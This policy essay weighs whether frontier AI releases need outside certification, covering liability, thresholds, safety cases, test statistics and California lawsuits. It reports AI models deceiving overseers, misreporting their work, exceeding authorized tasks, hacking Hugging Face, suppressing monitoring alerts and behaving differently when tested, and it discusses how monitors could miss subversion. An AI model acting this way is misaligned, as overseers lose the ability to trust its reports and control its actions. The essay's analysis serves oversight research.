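The best evidence on the other side is OpenAI's decision in September not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a major product it had planned to launch in October. OpenAI held the model back even though no law required it to get anyone's approval. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said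 it "didn't quite meet the bar".

This decision refutes the claim that developers never stop themselves. But GPT-6.1 Astra was an easy case in one respect. A model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is also a bad product, so the interests of OpenAI's customers and the public were aligned. A harder test would be a model that customers love but that makes it easier to attack a hospital. OpenAI was also under unusual scrutiny that month, after the Hugging Face attack and Florida's lawsuit. The decision is therefore only modest evidence of what the company would do with a more profitable model and less scrutiny.

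Karnofsky's account suggests that the pressure comes from competition and affects careful companies too. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said the company could not make commitments on its own while competitors were "blazing ahead". A rule that applied to every developer would reduce that pressure, and an outside certifier would not lose sales by enforcing it.

### Paying damages afterwards

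If companies had to pay for all the harm they caused, they would have a good reason to prevent it, and nobody would need to approve anything in advance. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell argued that liability tends to have two advantages over regulation. The people who run a risky activity often know more about it than a regulator does, and courts cost less because they deal only with cases where harm has occurred. He argued that regulation tends to have the advantage when the harm could be greater than the responsible party can pay for, or when that party could escape being sued, for instance because victims cannot trace the cause.

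The inability to pay matters most for frontier AI. Anthropic warned investors in its IPO filing that the insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. It added that it may be unable to insure some lesser AI liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. OpenAI had only about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks in 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, which cites the Financial Times.

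The companies also have money of their own. Anthropic has about $131 billion on hand, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. That would pay for almost any ordinary accident, but only about a quarter of a $500 billion catastrophe. Its shareholders also have a strong reason to be careful, because they could lose a company that investors were expected to value at more than $1 trillion. But once the company is bankrupt, any further harm costs them nothing more.

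Developers might also escape liability. If a terrorist group used several models to plan an attack, investigators might never learn which one had provided the crucial help. A developer could also argue that the terrorists, not the company, caused the deaths.

But liability is stronger than its critics sometimes suggest. In May 2025, a federal court in Florida treated a chatbot's language model as a product and let product-liability claims go ahead in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* (2026). The court also allowed claims against Google, which had supplied computing infrastructure.

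Insurance may also improve. EconoFact notes that insurers currently lack reliable data on AI losses. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports that insurers had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies by mid-2026, but it still predicts that insurance will be available for many losses short of a major catastrophe. Insurers had similar trouble pricing coverage for cyberattacks in the 2010s and largely adapted, according to Semafor. A law could require developers to carry insurance, which would give insurers their own reasons to inspect the safeguards.

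Shavell thought a society could use both liability and approval. Liability can handle harms that a company can pay for, and approval is easier to justify for the few that would bankrupt it. On this reasoning, certification should cover dangers such as biological weapons and large cyberattacks, while the courts handle bad advice from a chatbot. Florida's request for approval of "any" new model would be far too broad.

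### Telling adequate safeguards from inadequate ones

If OpenAI has no robust test for long-range autonomy, an outside certifier probably doesn't have one either, and moving the release decision to the certifier wouldn't create one.

Even with good tests, a certifier would have to decide how many hours a model's safeguards must resist attack, and nobody has set that number. Before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI gave the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, access to the model. In about ten hours, AISI's testers developed a universal jailbreak, a way past the safeguards that works across many different requests. Testers working for OpenAI found six more. OpenAI released the model because it judged that jailbreaks would be hard to discover, and that it could detect the people who used them and respond quickly.

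Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, has argued that the technology changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. Gallagher thinks Ball is probably right about the technical details, but objects that companies currently write the standards themselves.

A certifier is useful if it catches some unsafe models that developers would have released, without refusing too many safe ones. When nobody can measure an ability, the certifier can require the developer to assume the model has it. In the GPT-5.3-Codex case, it could have required the misalignment safeguards until OpenAI had a proper test for autonomy, which would have been less restrictive than refusing the model. But a certifier that refused every model with an unmeasured ability might refuse nearly all models, so its error rate on safe models matters as much as its skill at finding dangerous ones.

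### What delay costs, and who pays

Delaying a release can leave people less safe. The abilities that help an attacker break into a computer also help its owner find the flaw first. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, found new bugs in existing software during its early access to GPT-5.3-Codex and planned to report them. If a certifier held back such a model for three months, defenders would go without it, while attackers might be using a comparable model from elsewhere.

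That example also suggests a solution, because the testers were using the model before its release. A certifier could approve early access for hospitals, software companies and other vetted defenders while it continued to examine the public version. The certifier would have to approve access quickly, and some attackers might get through the vetting, a risk OpenAI acknowledges in its own trusted-access programme.

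OpenAI's Sam Altman and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made a broader argument for releasing models, writing that wide access lets more people help build a "resilience ecosystem" that can withstand and recover from AI's disruptions. They compared this to the road improvements, seat belts and traffic laws that made cars safer, according to the Los Angeles Times. The comparison works best for dangers that appear gradually and do limited damage each time, because society cannot learn from experience in the same way if the first accident kills thousands of people.

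Foreign models are a more serious difficulty. Chinese companies already produce models close to the frontier, so if American developers stopped, some of the risk would come from Chinese models instead, as the Institute for Law & AI acknowledges. An approval that takes a few weeks would reduce America's lead much less than a halt would. The United States could also require foreign companies to get a certificate before selling access to American customers, but it could do little about a foreign developer that published its model's weights.

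If a certifier refused an American model and a foreign company published an equally dangerous one six months later, the refusal would have delayed the danger by six months. Software companies could use that time to fix vulnerabilities, but it would hardly be enough to prepare for a new pathogen. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed an agreement with China that would require testing for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. If both countries kept to it, the problem would shrink considerably.

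The case for prior approval is stronger for American open-weight models than for any other kind of release, because releasing the weights can't be undone. But an open-weight developer can't rely on monitoring or account bans once the weights are public, so a certifier might refuse every highly capable open model. Much of the resulting harm would fall on researchers and small companies that depend on such models.

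Approval could also favour large companies. A big developer can spread the cost of lawyers and testers over large revenues and keep selling its existing models while it waits, but a start-up whose only model is awaiting approval may run out of money. The investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator made a related complaint about SB 1047, warning that its liability rules would stifle "Little Tech", according to Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass*. Limiting approval to frontier models answers most of this objection, since very few small companies can afford to train one. Those few are the most likely to challenge the leaders, so they would need a fast and predictable process, perhaps publicly funded.

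Officials might also abuse the power to refuse approval. When the government's export-control order forced Anthropic to switch off its two newest models in June, the company was already in a long dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models. Defense chief Pete Hegseth boasted that weekend that he had kicked Anthropic out "forever", which Fortune (2026) took as a sign of lasting government enmity. This doesn't prove that the order was a punishment. But if a certifier answered to the same officials, they could also hurt a company they disliked by having a safe model refused, and the public would lose the use of it.

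### An illustrative calculation

A simple formula brings these considerations together. Approval pays when

p × d × H > (1 − p) × f × B + C

The left side is the average harm per model that approval prevents. p is the chance that a model is unsafe to release, d is the share of unsafe models that only the certifier would catch, and H is the average net loss from releasing an unsafe model. The right side is the loss that approval causes. The certifier wrongly refuses a share f of safe models, each of these refusals loses a benefit B, and delay causes a loss C for every model.

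Nobody knows the true values, but suppose for illustration that 1 percent of models are unsafe (p), each unsafe release does $500 billion of harm (H), the certifier wrongly refuses 10 percent of safe models (f), each wrongful refusal loses $10 billion in benefits (B), and delay costs $1 billion per model (C). Without a certifier, the expected harm is 1 percent of $500 billion, or $5 billion per model. With one, wrongful refusals cost 99 percent × 10 percent × $10 billion, or $0.99 billion per model, and delay raises the total to $1.99 billion. The certifier therefore has to prevent at least $1.99 billion of the $5 billion in expected harm, which means it must catch at least about 40 percent of unsafe models (d).

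The figures for B and C are at least plausible in size. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to thezvi, or about $5.6 billion a month. If a new model would raise that by 18 percent, a month's delay would cost about $1 billion in sales, and a ten-month refusal would cost about $10 billion. The lost benefit could be larger than the lost sales, because customers usually gain more than they pay, or smaller, because some would buy from a competitor instead.

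The table changes one input at a time.

| Input changed | Share of unsafe models that only the certifier must catch (break-even d) |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| p = 5% | 8% |
| p = 0.5% | 80% |
| p = 0.1% | Approval cannot pay |
| H = $5 trillion | 4% |
| H = $100 billion | Approval cannot pay |
| f = 1% | 22% |
| f = 30% | 79% |
| C = $200 million | 24% |
| C = $5 billion | Approval cannot pay |

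The result depends heavily on p and H, the two inputs that people know least about. With the other figures unchanged, H has to be at least $199 billion before even a perfect certifier is worth having. H is an average over all unsafe releases, not the worst case. If one unsafe model in ten caused a $500 billion disaster and the other nine did no harm, H would be only $50 billion, and even a perfect certifier would not be worth having. But including human extinction can make H so large that almost any certifier seems worth having, even one that refuses most safe models, and the formula is then little help in designing a scheme.

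The earlier objections also change the inputs. If a foreign developer will soon publish an equally dangerous model, refusing the American one prevents less harm, so H falls. H also excludes accidents like the Hugging Face attack, which a release condition doesn't prevent. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is a reason to lower d, because a certifier gets no credit for stopping a model that its developer would have stopped anyway. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute is a reason to raise d, but only slightly, because nobody has shown that the release was unsafe. A 40 percent share could also be hard to reach, because certifiers will most easily catch familiar dangers, which developers are also likely to catch.

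Approval would be easier to justify under this formula if a legislature required it only for models that cross a capability threshold, such as the ability to give substantial help with biological weapons, because a larger share of those models would be unsafe. If that raised p from 1 percent to 5 percent, approval would be worthwhile even if just one unsafe model in twelve was caught by the certifier and no one else. But someone outside the company would have to check any claim that a model fell below the threshold, since OpenAI relied on a similar claim when it released GPT-5.3-Codex without the disputed safeguards.

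## What a certifier would have to check

To certify a frontier model, someone outside the company would have to find that the safety protocol is adequate, that the developer followed it, and that the model itself is acceptably safe. Each finding needs its own evidence, and a developer can succeed on one and fail on another.

To judge whether a protocol is adequate, the certifier mostly compares it with a standard. The rule at issue in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute would have failed this check, because OpenAI itself called the rule's wording ambiguous.

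To find out whether the developer followed the protocol, the certifier needs records and staff, because a developer can break a sound policy by accident. In May 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some training runs had broken its policy on chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. The policy was to avoid rewarding a model for what it writes there, because the model might learn to write reasoning that looks good but reveals little. According to *OpenAI Just Admitted a Safety Process Went Wrong During Training*, a post on the community site Skool, the mistake affected models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, though OpenAI saw no clear sign that it had made them harder to monitor.

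Employees may also know about a lapse before executives act on it. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman report in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* that two employees emailed top executives months before the company's models went rogue. The employees worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. A certifier who read only the protocol would have missed their warning.

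GPT-6.1 Astra shows why a certifier should judge the model separately from the protocol. OpenAI tested the model, it did badly and the company held it back, so the protocol worked even though the model failed. A model can also turn out harmless under a careless protocol, and a certifier who checked only the model would then have no warning about the next one.

Much of a standard already exists. Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues chaired the groups behind the safety chapter of the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which AI companies can choose to sign. METR has compared twelve company policies and written a template based mainly on the Code. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning,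 the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. These sources yield eight criteria but seldom set pass marks, so a certifier would have to set most of the pass marks itself.

### Capability thresholds

Companies that sign the Code agree to sort each serious risk into tiers. According to the passage METR quotes, they must define the tiers by what a model can do, make them measurable, and include at least one tier that the model has not reached. The unreached tier is useful because it makes the company choose safeguards before it has a finished model to sell.

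Company thresholds are often less precise. Microsoft prefers qualitative ones because they are more flexible. OpenAI measures a model's help with biological weapons against the tools people had in 2021, while Microsoft's lowest rating allows whatever information is already public, so the two companies could rate the same model differently. METR's template has a more precise threshold for hacking, which a model reaches if it succeeds half the time on challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours.

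A certifier should approve a company's thresholds if they cover every danger on a common list and an outsider with the test results could tell which tier a model is in. Without a common list, a company could pass by leaving out its hardest problem. Meta's policy covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, while Google DeepMind's also covers manipulation, automated AI research and misalignment.

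OpenAI's Sam Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, have since proposed that AI developers prove their safeguards whenever a model is about to pass an agreed capability limit. They would base the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, combined with other evaluations. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published perplexity values, because they come from its internal code. A certifier would have to run the model on text it chose itself, and would still need separate tests for each danger.

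### Quality of the tests

A weak test can make a dangerous model look safe. The usual reason is poor elicitation, meaning the testers did not get the model to do its best. They might have given it no tools, too little time or clumsy instructions. Only seven of the twelve policies METR compared included a commitment to avoid underestimating a model in this way.

A certifier should accept a capability test if the testers tried at least as hard as a well-equipped attacker would, including on a version of the model trained not to refuse. A second team should be able to repeat the test and get roughly the same result. The developer should also have tested the version it plans to release, or shown that training after the test changed nothing important.

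METR's template adds a safety margin to allow for uncertainty. If the threshold is an eight-hour hacking task, for example, a certifier might treat a model that can complete six-hour tasks as having reached it. That would sometimes require expensive safeguards for a model that didn't need them, but the developer could avoid the cost by running a better test.

### Safeguards against misuse

For models that could help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons, METR's template requires monitoring, refusal training, filters on inputs and outputs, and identity checks on customers who want the most sensitive abilities. The developer must also verify that testers cannot find a universal jailbreak in thousands of hours of attacks. AISI's testers found one in GPT-5.3-Codex in about ten hours.

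But GPT-5.3-Codex was rated High for cybersecurity, and for dangerous hacking ability the template calls only for "best-effort" refusals and filters, along with identity checks and monitoring. The model might therefore have met the template despite the jailbreak. METR warns that the template's safeguards may not be enough for the dangers they address, and a certifier should take that warning seriously.

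The pass mark should specify how many hours the attackers had, how skilled they were and what they knew about the defences, because a claim that experts tried to break the safeguards could otherwise describe a single afternoon of testing. If the developer relies on catching people who get past the safeguards, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.3-Codex, the certifier should test this by having its own testers misuse the model and timing how long the company takes to shut off their accounts.

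### The model's own behaviour

Besides testing how customers could misuse the model, a certifier has to check what it does with an honest customer's instructions, particularly when it works alone for hours. GPT-6.1 Astra did worse on this than its predecessor.

A maximum rate for each kind of misbehaviour would be a better pass mark than "no worse than the last model", because the last model may have been bad. The limit should be much lower for disabling a safeguard than for overstating how much of a task is finished. The tests should include jobs as long as the ones customers will assign.

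A certifier should also check whether the model can tell when it is being tested, because a model that behaves well only when it detects a test should not count as passing. OpenAI wants developers to track this awareness and set levels at which it would block a run, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI would also keep automated graders from seeing a model's chain of thought, to avoid repeating the training mistake it disclosed in May.

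### Security of the weights

Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's filters, identity checks or monitoring, and can train away its refusals. Eleven of the twelve policies cover weight security. For its most serious tiers, METR's template uses SL3, a security level defined by the research organisation RAND and meant to stop theft by most malicious attackers. The developer must reach SL3 before developing the model, since someone could steal the weights as soon as they exist.

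To pass, a developer should have outside specialists try to steal a decoy file held under the same protection as the real weights. They should also try with an ordinary employee's access. For a model with advanced hacking ability, the test also has to cover theft by the model itself.

The template sensibly waives much of this for models weaker than one whose weights are already public, since there would be little point in guarding a model when anyone can download a stronger one.

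### Internal deployment

Under the Code, the safety framework covers every model a company is developing, selling or using, according to the law firm Kennedys. OpenAI's documents have been narrower. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for the EU and California rules, covers released models but internal ones only "in some cases", for risks from getting around oversight. The September proposal covers reinforcement learning but neither internal use nor release, as The Indian Express notes.

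In November OpenAI went further with *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which describes three stages (research in isolated environments, use by employees, and release) and a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. The company now trains frontier models without live internet access and monitors every internal deployment that uses tools.

A protocol should pass if every capable model in the company has a recorded stage, a list of what it may access, and a named person who approved its move to that stage. The certifier can check this by starting with the company's computing logs instead of its paperwork. It could sample large jobs from the logs, identify the model running in each, and see whether that model had permission to do what it was doing.

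### Incident response

Since the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI has aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If an alert suggests a serious security breach, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). A model could therefore continue the activity for an hour after a concern surfaces, even if OpenAI met both deadlines.

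IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI has also built a control that stops further output from research workloads within 35 seconds of an instruction. If it works as reported, deciding to use it would take longer than the shutdown itself. The control operates from the servers that run the models, so research teams don't have to build their own.

The certifier should run an unannounced drill. It would plant a realistic sign of trouble, perhaps at night, and measure how long the company took to notice it, stop the model and preserve the records. OpenAI proposes to store those records in a form that nobody can alter.

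The protocol also has to define an incident. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) wants a model's attempt to misbehave to count even if a safeguard stopped it or the model gave up. That is the better rule for a certifier, because repeated failed attempts are evidence about the model, and the developer wouldn't have to report them if only actual harm counted.

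### Who may change the protocol

All twelve policies that METR examined provide for updates, which they need because a fixed protocol would soon be out of date. But a certificate means little if the developer can weaken the protocol a week later.

Under OpenAI's proposal, the head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist could each veto a training run, according to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Someone outside the training team would look for holes in the safety argument, estimate the risk independently and write a dissent report, to which the team would have to reply. This is better than a single executive's signature, but all the vetoes belong to senior people at one company, who may be under the same commercial pressure. thezvi would extend vetoes to the board and to technical staff.

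The simplest test for a certifier is whether a change tightens or loosens the protocol. The company should be able to tighten it immediately and tell the certifier afterwards, but should wait for approval before loosening it. Companies will sometimes disagree about which kind of change they are making, so the certifier should see every change. The company should also finish assessing a model under the rules that applied when the assessment began. Otherwise, it could lower a threshold after seeing the results.

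### A short safety case

A developer could meet all eight criteria without showing that together they make a model safe. A safety case is meant to show this. Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, borrow the method from industries such as aviation and nuclear power and argue that both companies and regulators could use it. They describe a safety case as an argument about safety in a particular setting, as do Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. For example, a model might be acceptably safe for a few vetted security firms but not for the public.

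Suppose a developer wants to run a coding agent, Model X, on its own servers and sell businesses access to it for six months. Part of the safety case would deal with sabotage, and the top claim in that part might be: "In this use, Model X will not cause severe harm by covertly working against its developer or customers."

Sub-claims for this argument already exist. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups to assess its models from inside the company. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine four claims about subversion, which thezvi lists in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The table pairs these claims with the kind of evidence Model X's developer might offer.

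| Sub-claim | Evidence | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not incentivize subversion | A review of the training tasks and of what they rewarded | Reviewers read only a sample of the tasks |
| Strong tests do not elicit subversion | Clean results in situations built to tempt the model | The model may recognise the tests |
| The model has not attempted subversion in internal use | Complete logs of employees' use, searched by monitors | The monitors may miss an attempt |
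| Reasoning behind subversion would be detectable | Monitors caught examples that testers had planted | Real attempts may look different |

The safety case is most vulnerable at the claim that reasoning behind subversion would be detectable, because two of the other claims depend on it. Logs that show no subversion attempts are reassuring only if the monitors would have caught one, and good test results are more convincing if testers can read the model's reasons for behaving well.

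It is also the claim with the least encouraging recent evidence. In September Pachocki acknowledged that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, according to Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială*. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed then warned its board that human supervisors could become unable to understand the text in which models reason. OpenAI accuses them of sharing sensitive information without following its procedures, but one of its research managers wrote internally that he "fully" agreed with their recommendations. InfoCom reports that OpenAI also finds that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable, and that it wants the proof required at the first capability limit to focus on this problem.

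Model X's developer could also claim that even a successful attempt would do limited damage. The safety argument can rely heavily on this claim during training, because the developer controls the environment. It can rely on it less after release, when customers connect the model to their own files and systems. OpenAI relies more on alignment and system-level controls as models gain access. The argument for release therefore depends more on the evidence that is hardest to get.

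A safety case can also fail because nobody thought of a danger. thezvi worries about arguments that list the known risks and deal with each in turn, and doubts that OpenAI's guidelines would add up to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft. A certifier who insisted on that rigour now might have to refuse every frontier model. A more practical certifier could require the developer to identify the weakest part of its safety case and accept limits that compensate for it. If the monitoring of Model X is doubtful, the certificate could bar the model from changing live systems without a person's approval.

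### How much a clean test can show

If testers give Model X 300 tasks designed to get it to disable a safeguard, and it never does, its true failure rate on such tasks could still be almost 1 percent.

To see why, let p be the true chance of failure on each task. If the tasks are independent, the chance of n tasks without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which so clean a result would happen only 5 percent of the time:

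(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

With 300 clean runs, the upper bound is 3/300, or 1 percent. Testers need about 300,000 clean runs to show a rate below 1 in 100,000. The test can't show whether the true rate is much lower than the bound, or zero.

Whether 1 percent is good enough depends on the harm and the number of uses. If customers put the model in a similar position a million times, a 1 percent rate means 10,000 failures, and a rate of 1 in 100,000 still means ten. Ten failures would be tolerable if they were exaggerated progress reports, but not if they were attacks on a hospital's network.

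A thousand copies of a model working in parallel could finish 300,000 one-hour tasks in under two weeks, but writing 300,000 tasks that differ in ways that matter is much harder. If the testers write 30 tasks and run each ten times, and the model's behaviour depends mostly on the task, they have closer to 30 independent trials than 300, and the bound is about 10 percent.

A developer can also get a clean result by testing many versions of a model. A version that fails 1 percent of the time has about a 5 percent chance of completing 300 runs without a failure. If the developer tests 20 such versions, there is about a 63 percent chance that at least one will have no failures, and the developer can submit that one. The certifier therefore needs the results for every version, including those the developer abandoned. After the developer fixes a failure, the certifier should use new tasks, because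 the model may have learned the old ones.

Imperfect monitoring weakens the bound further. If monitors catch only a share s of real attempts, n tasks without an alarm give a bound of about 3/(n × s). With 30,000 logged tasks, the bound is 1 in 10,000 if the monitors are perfect and 1 in 1,000 if they catch one attempt in ten. Nobody knows s for attempts unlike those that testers have planted, which is why the detectability claim is important to Model X's safety case.

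None of this arithmetic works for jailbreaks, because it assumes that the tests are a random sample of what will happen. Attackers look for a request that works and then share it. A model could refuse 300,000 ordinary harmful requests and still comply with the next cleverly worded one, so for misuse, the hours of skilled attack a model withstands are a better measure than the number of requests it refuses.

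### When tests don't resemble real use

The 3/n bound applies only to situations like those in the test. Suppose 1 percent of real use is of a kind the testers never tried, and the model fails in 10 percent of those cases. The overall failure rate is then at least 1 in 1,000, even if 300,000 clean runs had put the bound for familiar situations at 1 in 100,000. Another million runs like those already done would not reveal the problem.

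This has already happened on a small scale. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving some of its staff a model trained to work on long tasks. The model failed in new ways that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, then restored it in limited form after building new tests from the failures, improving the model's training, and adding monitoring that follows a whole task.

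OpenAI took this as support for releasing models in stages and learning from each one. The episode does support a trial stage with few users, close monitoring and an easy way to stop. It also shows that a certificate based only on the original tests would have been wrong about that model. A certifier could approve a small release first and widen it after, say, 50,000 monitored tasks. That would help only with failures that are survivable and frequent enough to appear in a small trial. A model that gave crucial help to one would-be bioterrorist in a million users would probably pass the trial.

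Differences between testing and use are harder to fix when a model can recognise tests, because the model itself may then behave differently when tested. More realistic tests help, as does comparing the model's behaviour in tests with logs of its ordinary work, which the developer already has if it monitors internal use. If the two differ, the certifier should give more weight to the logs.

### What the certificate should specify

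A certificate should identify the model's exact weights, for example by a digital fingerprint of the file, along with the tools the model can use, its safeguards, the kinds of customer who may have it and the version of the protocol that applied. A name such as "Model X" would be too vague on its own, because companies sell many configurations under one name. A company whose model was certified with filters could not then sell it without them.

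Any further training, new tool, wider permissions, weaker safeguard or less closely vetted group of customers would void the certificate unless the certifier had approved that kind of change in advance. The EU's rules provide a starting point. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI must revise its report on a model if later training changes the model's capabilities or if new integrations increase the risk. A correction to the billing page needn't affect the certificate. For cases in between, the developer should notify the certifier and give it a few days to object.

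A certificate should also expire even if the model never changes, because attackers find new jailbreaks, other companies build tools that make an old model more capable, and researchers design better tests. Six months is a reasonable maximum for the most capable models. Blockport reports that OpenAI has committed under the EU rules to reconsider its reports on such models at the same interval. Renewal should concentrate on what is new, including every incident since the last review, so that the certifier doesn't spend its time repeating old tests. If the developer applies on time but the certifier is late, the old certificate could stay valid for a short fixed period, so that users such as hospitals don't lose access to a product because of a backlog.

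New evidence may emerge in less than six months. OpenAI's proposal reportedly includes a plan to pause all affected training as soon as a new problem, such as a security hole, could invalidate the safety case. A certificate needs a similar rule for release, and the developer should have to report such a problem within about a day. The certifier could then suspend the certificate immediately on a credible warning, but withdraw it permanently only after the developer had a chance to respond.

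The scope of a withdrawal should depend on what went wrong. If the protocol turns out to be inadequate, the certifier should re-examine every model certified under it. If the developer broke a sound protocol, the certifier should reopen the cases whose evidence the breach affected. A fault in one model may affect only that model and others that share its training. For example, OpenAI hopes to reuse the base model behind GPT-6.1 Astra for later versions, and refusing to certify one version need not prevent that if the new training fixes the fault.

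Customers also need protection from a sudden withdrawal. The certificate could name an older, certified model that the developer would switch them to. The certifier could also begin with a narrower step, such as turning off the dangerous ability or closing the model to new customers. Expiry and withdrawal have little effect on open weights. Before approving an open-weights release, the certifier would have to assume that users will remove the safeguards and that the model will still be in use years later, with better tools than anyone has tested it with.

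## When a court may block a release or approve a safety protocol

A judge can act on a new AI model only if someone sues and shows that the developer has broken a law or is about to. In 2026, plaintiffs mostly rely on older laws that don't mention AI. A statute about frontier models could remove some of their difficulties, but the limits set by the US Constitution would remain.

### Who can sue

In federal court, a plaintiff needs standing, which means an actual or imminent injury of its own that the defendant caused and that the court's order would probably fix. This is hard to show before a model is released, because no customer has used it and a judge may regard the fear of a catastrophe as a grievance that everyone shares.

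Even Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents hacked, might not have standing to ask for an order about future models. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), the Supreme Court held that a man whom police had put in a chokehold could not get an injunction against future chokeholds, because he had not shown that the police were likely to choke him again. He could still seek damages. Campaign groups have a further problem in federal court, because the Supreme Court held in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024) that an organisation cannot create standing by spending money to oppose something.

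State courts have their own rules on standing, and California's are easier to meet. Its Unfair Competition Law once let anyone sue on behalf of the general public, even without an injury, according to the law firm Manatt's *The UCL and You*. Voters narrowed this in 2004, and private plaintiffs must now have lost money or property because of the practice they are suing over, though the loss can be modest. An appeals court accepted a claim by people who said they had paid for mental health coverage they couldn't use, as Mealey's reported in *California court revives UCL mental health coverage claims against Kaiser* (2023). A ChatGPT subscriber who paid because of a false safety claim could make a similar argument.

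An organisation can qualify too. In 2023, in a suit by California's medical association against the insurer Aetna, the state's Supreme Court held that staff time and money can count as a loss if the organisation diverted them to deal with a practice that threatened its existing mission. The cost of the lawsuit doesn't count, and a group formed just to sue wouldn't qualify because it would have no existing mission. The four nonprofits would therefore need evidence such as time sheets showing that employees left other projects to deal with harm from the companies' models.

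Public prosecutors don't have to show any loss. The attorney general and some city attorneys can bring these cases, as the San Diego City Attorney did against the health insurer Kaiser. A single city attorney could therefore ask a court to hold back a frontier model.

### What the developer must have done wrong

The Unfair Competition Law lets a judge act against anyone who "proposes to engage" in an unlawful, unfair or fraudulent practice, so a plaintiff does not have to wait for a release.

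A practice is unlawful if it breaks another law. Releasing a model in breach of the developer's own framework might violate SB 53 and so qualify. If a private group made this claim, the developer would probably argue that the legislature left enforcement of SB 53 to the attorney general.

Fraud, which here includes statements likely to mislead the public, may be the easiest claim to prove, but it is the least useful for stopping a release. A judge would naturally order the company to stop making false statements about safety, and the company could comply and still release the model.

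Unfairness is vaguer, and California's appeals courts disagree about how to test for it. Some weigh a practice's harm against its usefulness, while others look for a conflict with a policy the legislature has already adopted. The California Supreme Court held that hospitals had no duty under the Unfair Competition Law to disclose certain emergency room fees beyond what statutes and regulations already required (*Supreme Court Minutes*, 2024). A developer could cite that case to argue that SB 53 likewise sets the limit of its duties. Plaintiffs could answer that SB 53 covers disclosure at length but hardly addresses how safe a model must be, so a court would not be adding to a rule the legislature had settled.

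A public nuisance claim requires substantial and unreasonable harm to the community. California's Civil Code lets public officials sue to end a nuisance, and the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on that power and on the Unfair Competition Law. A private plaintiff normally needs an injury different in kind from everyone else's. According to Hetzscholdt's *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX* (2026), the nonprofits may be able to avoid this requirement because they sued under the Unfair Competition Law's bans on unlawful and unfair practices. If a judge accepts a nuisance as an unlawful practice, the nonprofits would instead need to show that they lost money.

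A judge can stop a threatened nuisance before it does harm, but will usually want evidence that the harm is probable. The Hugging Face attack is good evidence that careless testing endangers other people's computers. According to the Associated Press, Bonta also cites OpenAI's own October report that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. Neither is much evidence of how a released model would behave with its safeguards switched on, so the nuisance claim supports an order about testing better than an order about release.

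### Getting an order before the trial

By the time a lawsuit over a model's release reached trial, the developer would probably have replaced the model with a newer one, so plaintiffs who want to stop a release need a temporary injunction.

The federal test for a preliminary injunction comes from *Winter v. NRDC* (2008), in which environmental groups tried to limit the US Navy's use of sonar in training because it could harm whales. A plaintiff must show that it is likely to win at trial, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the injunction, that the balance of hardships favours it, and that the injunction is in the public interest. The Supreme Court rejected the lower court's view that a "possibility" of irreparable harm could be enough, and lifted the restrictions the Navy had challenged.

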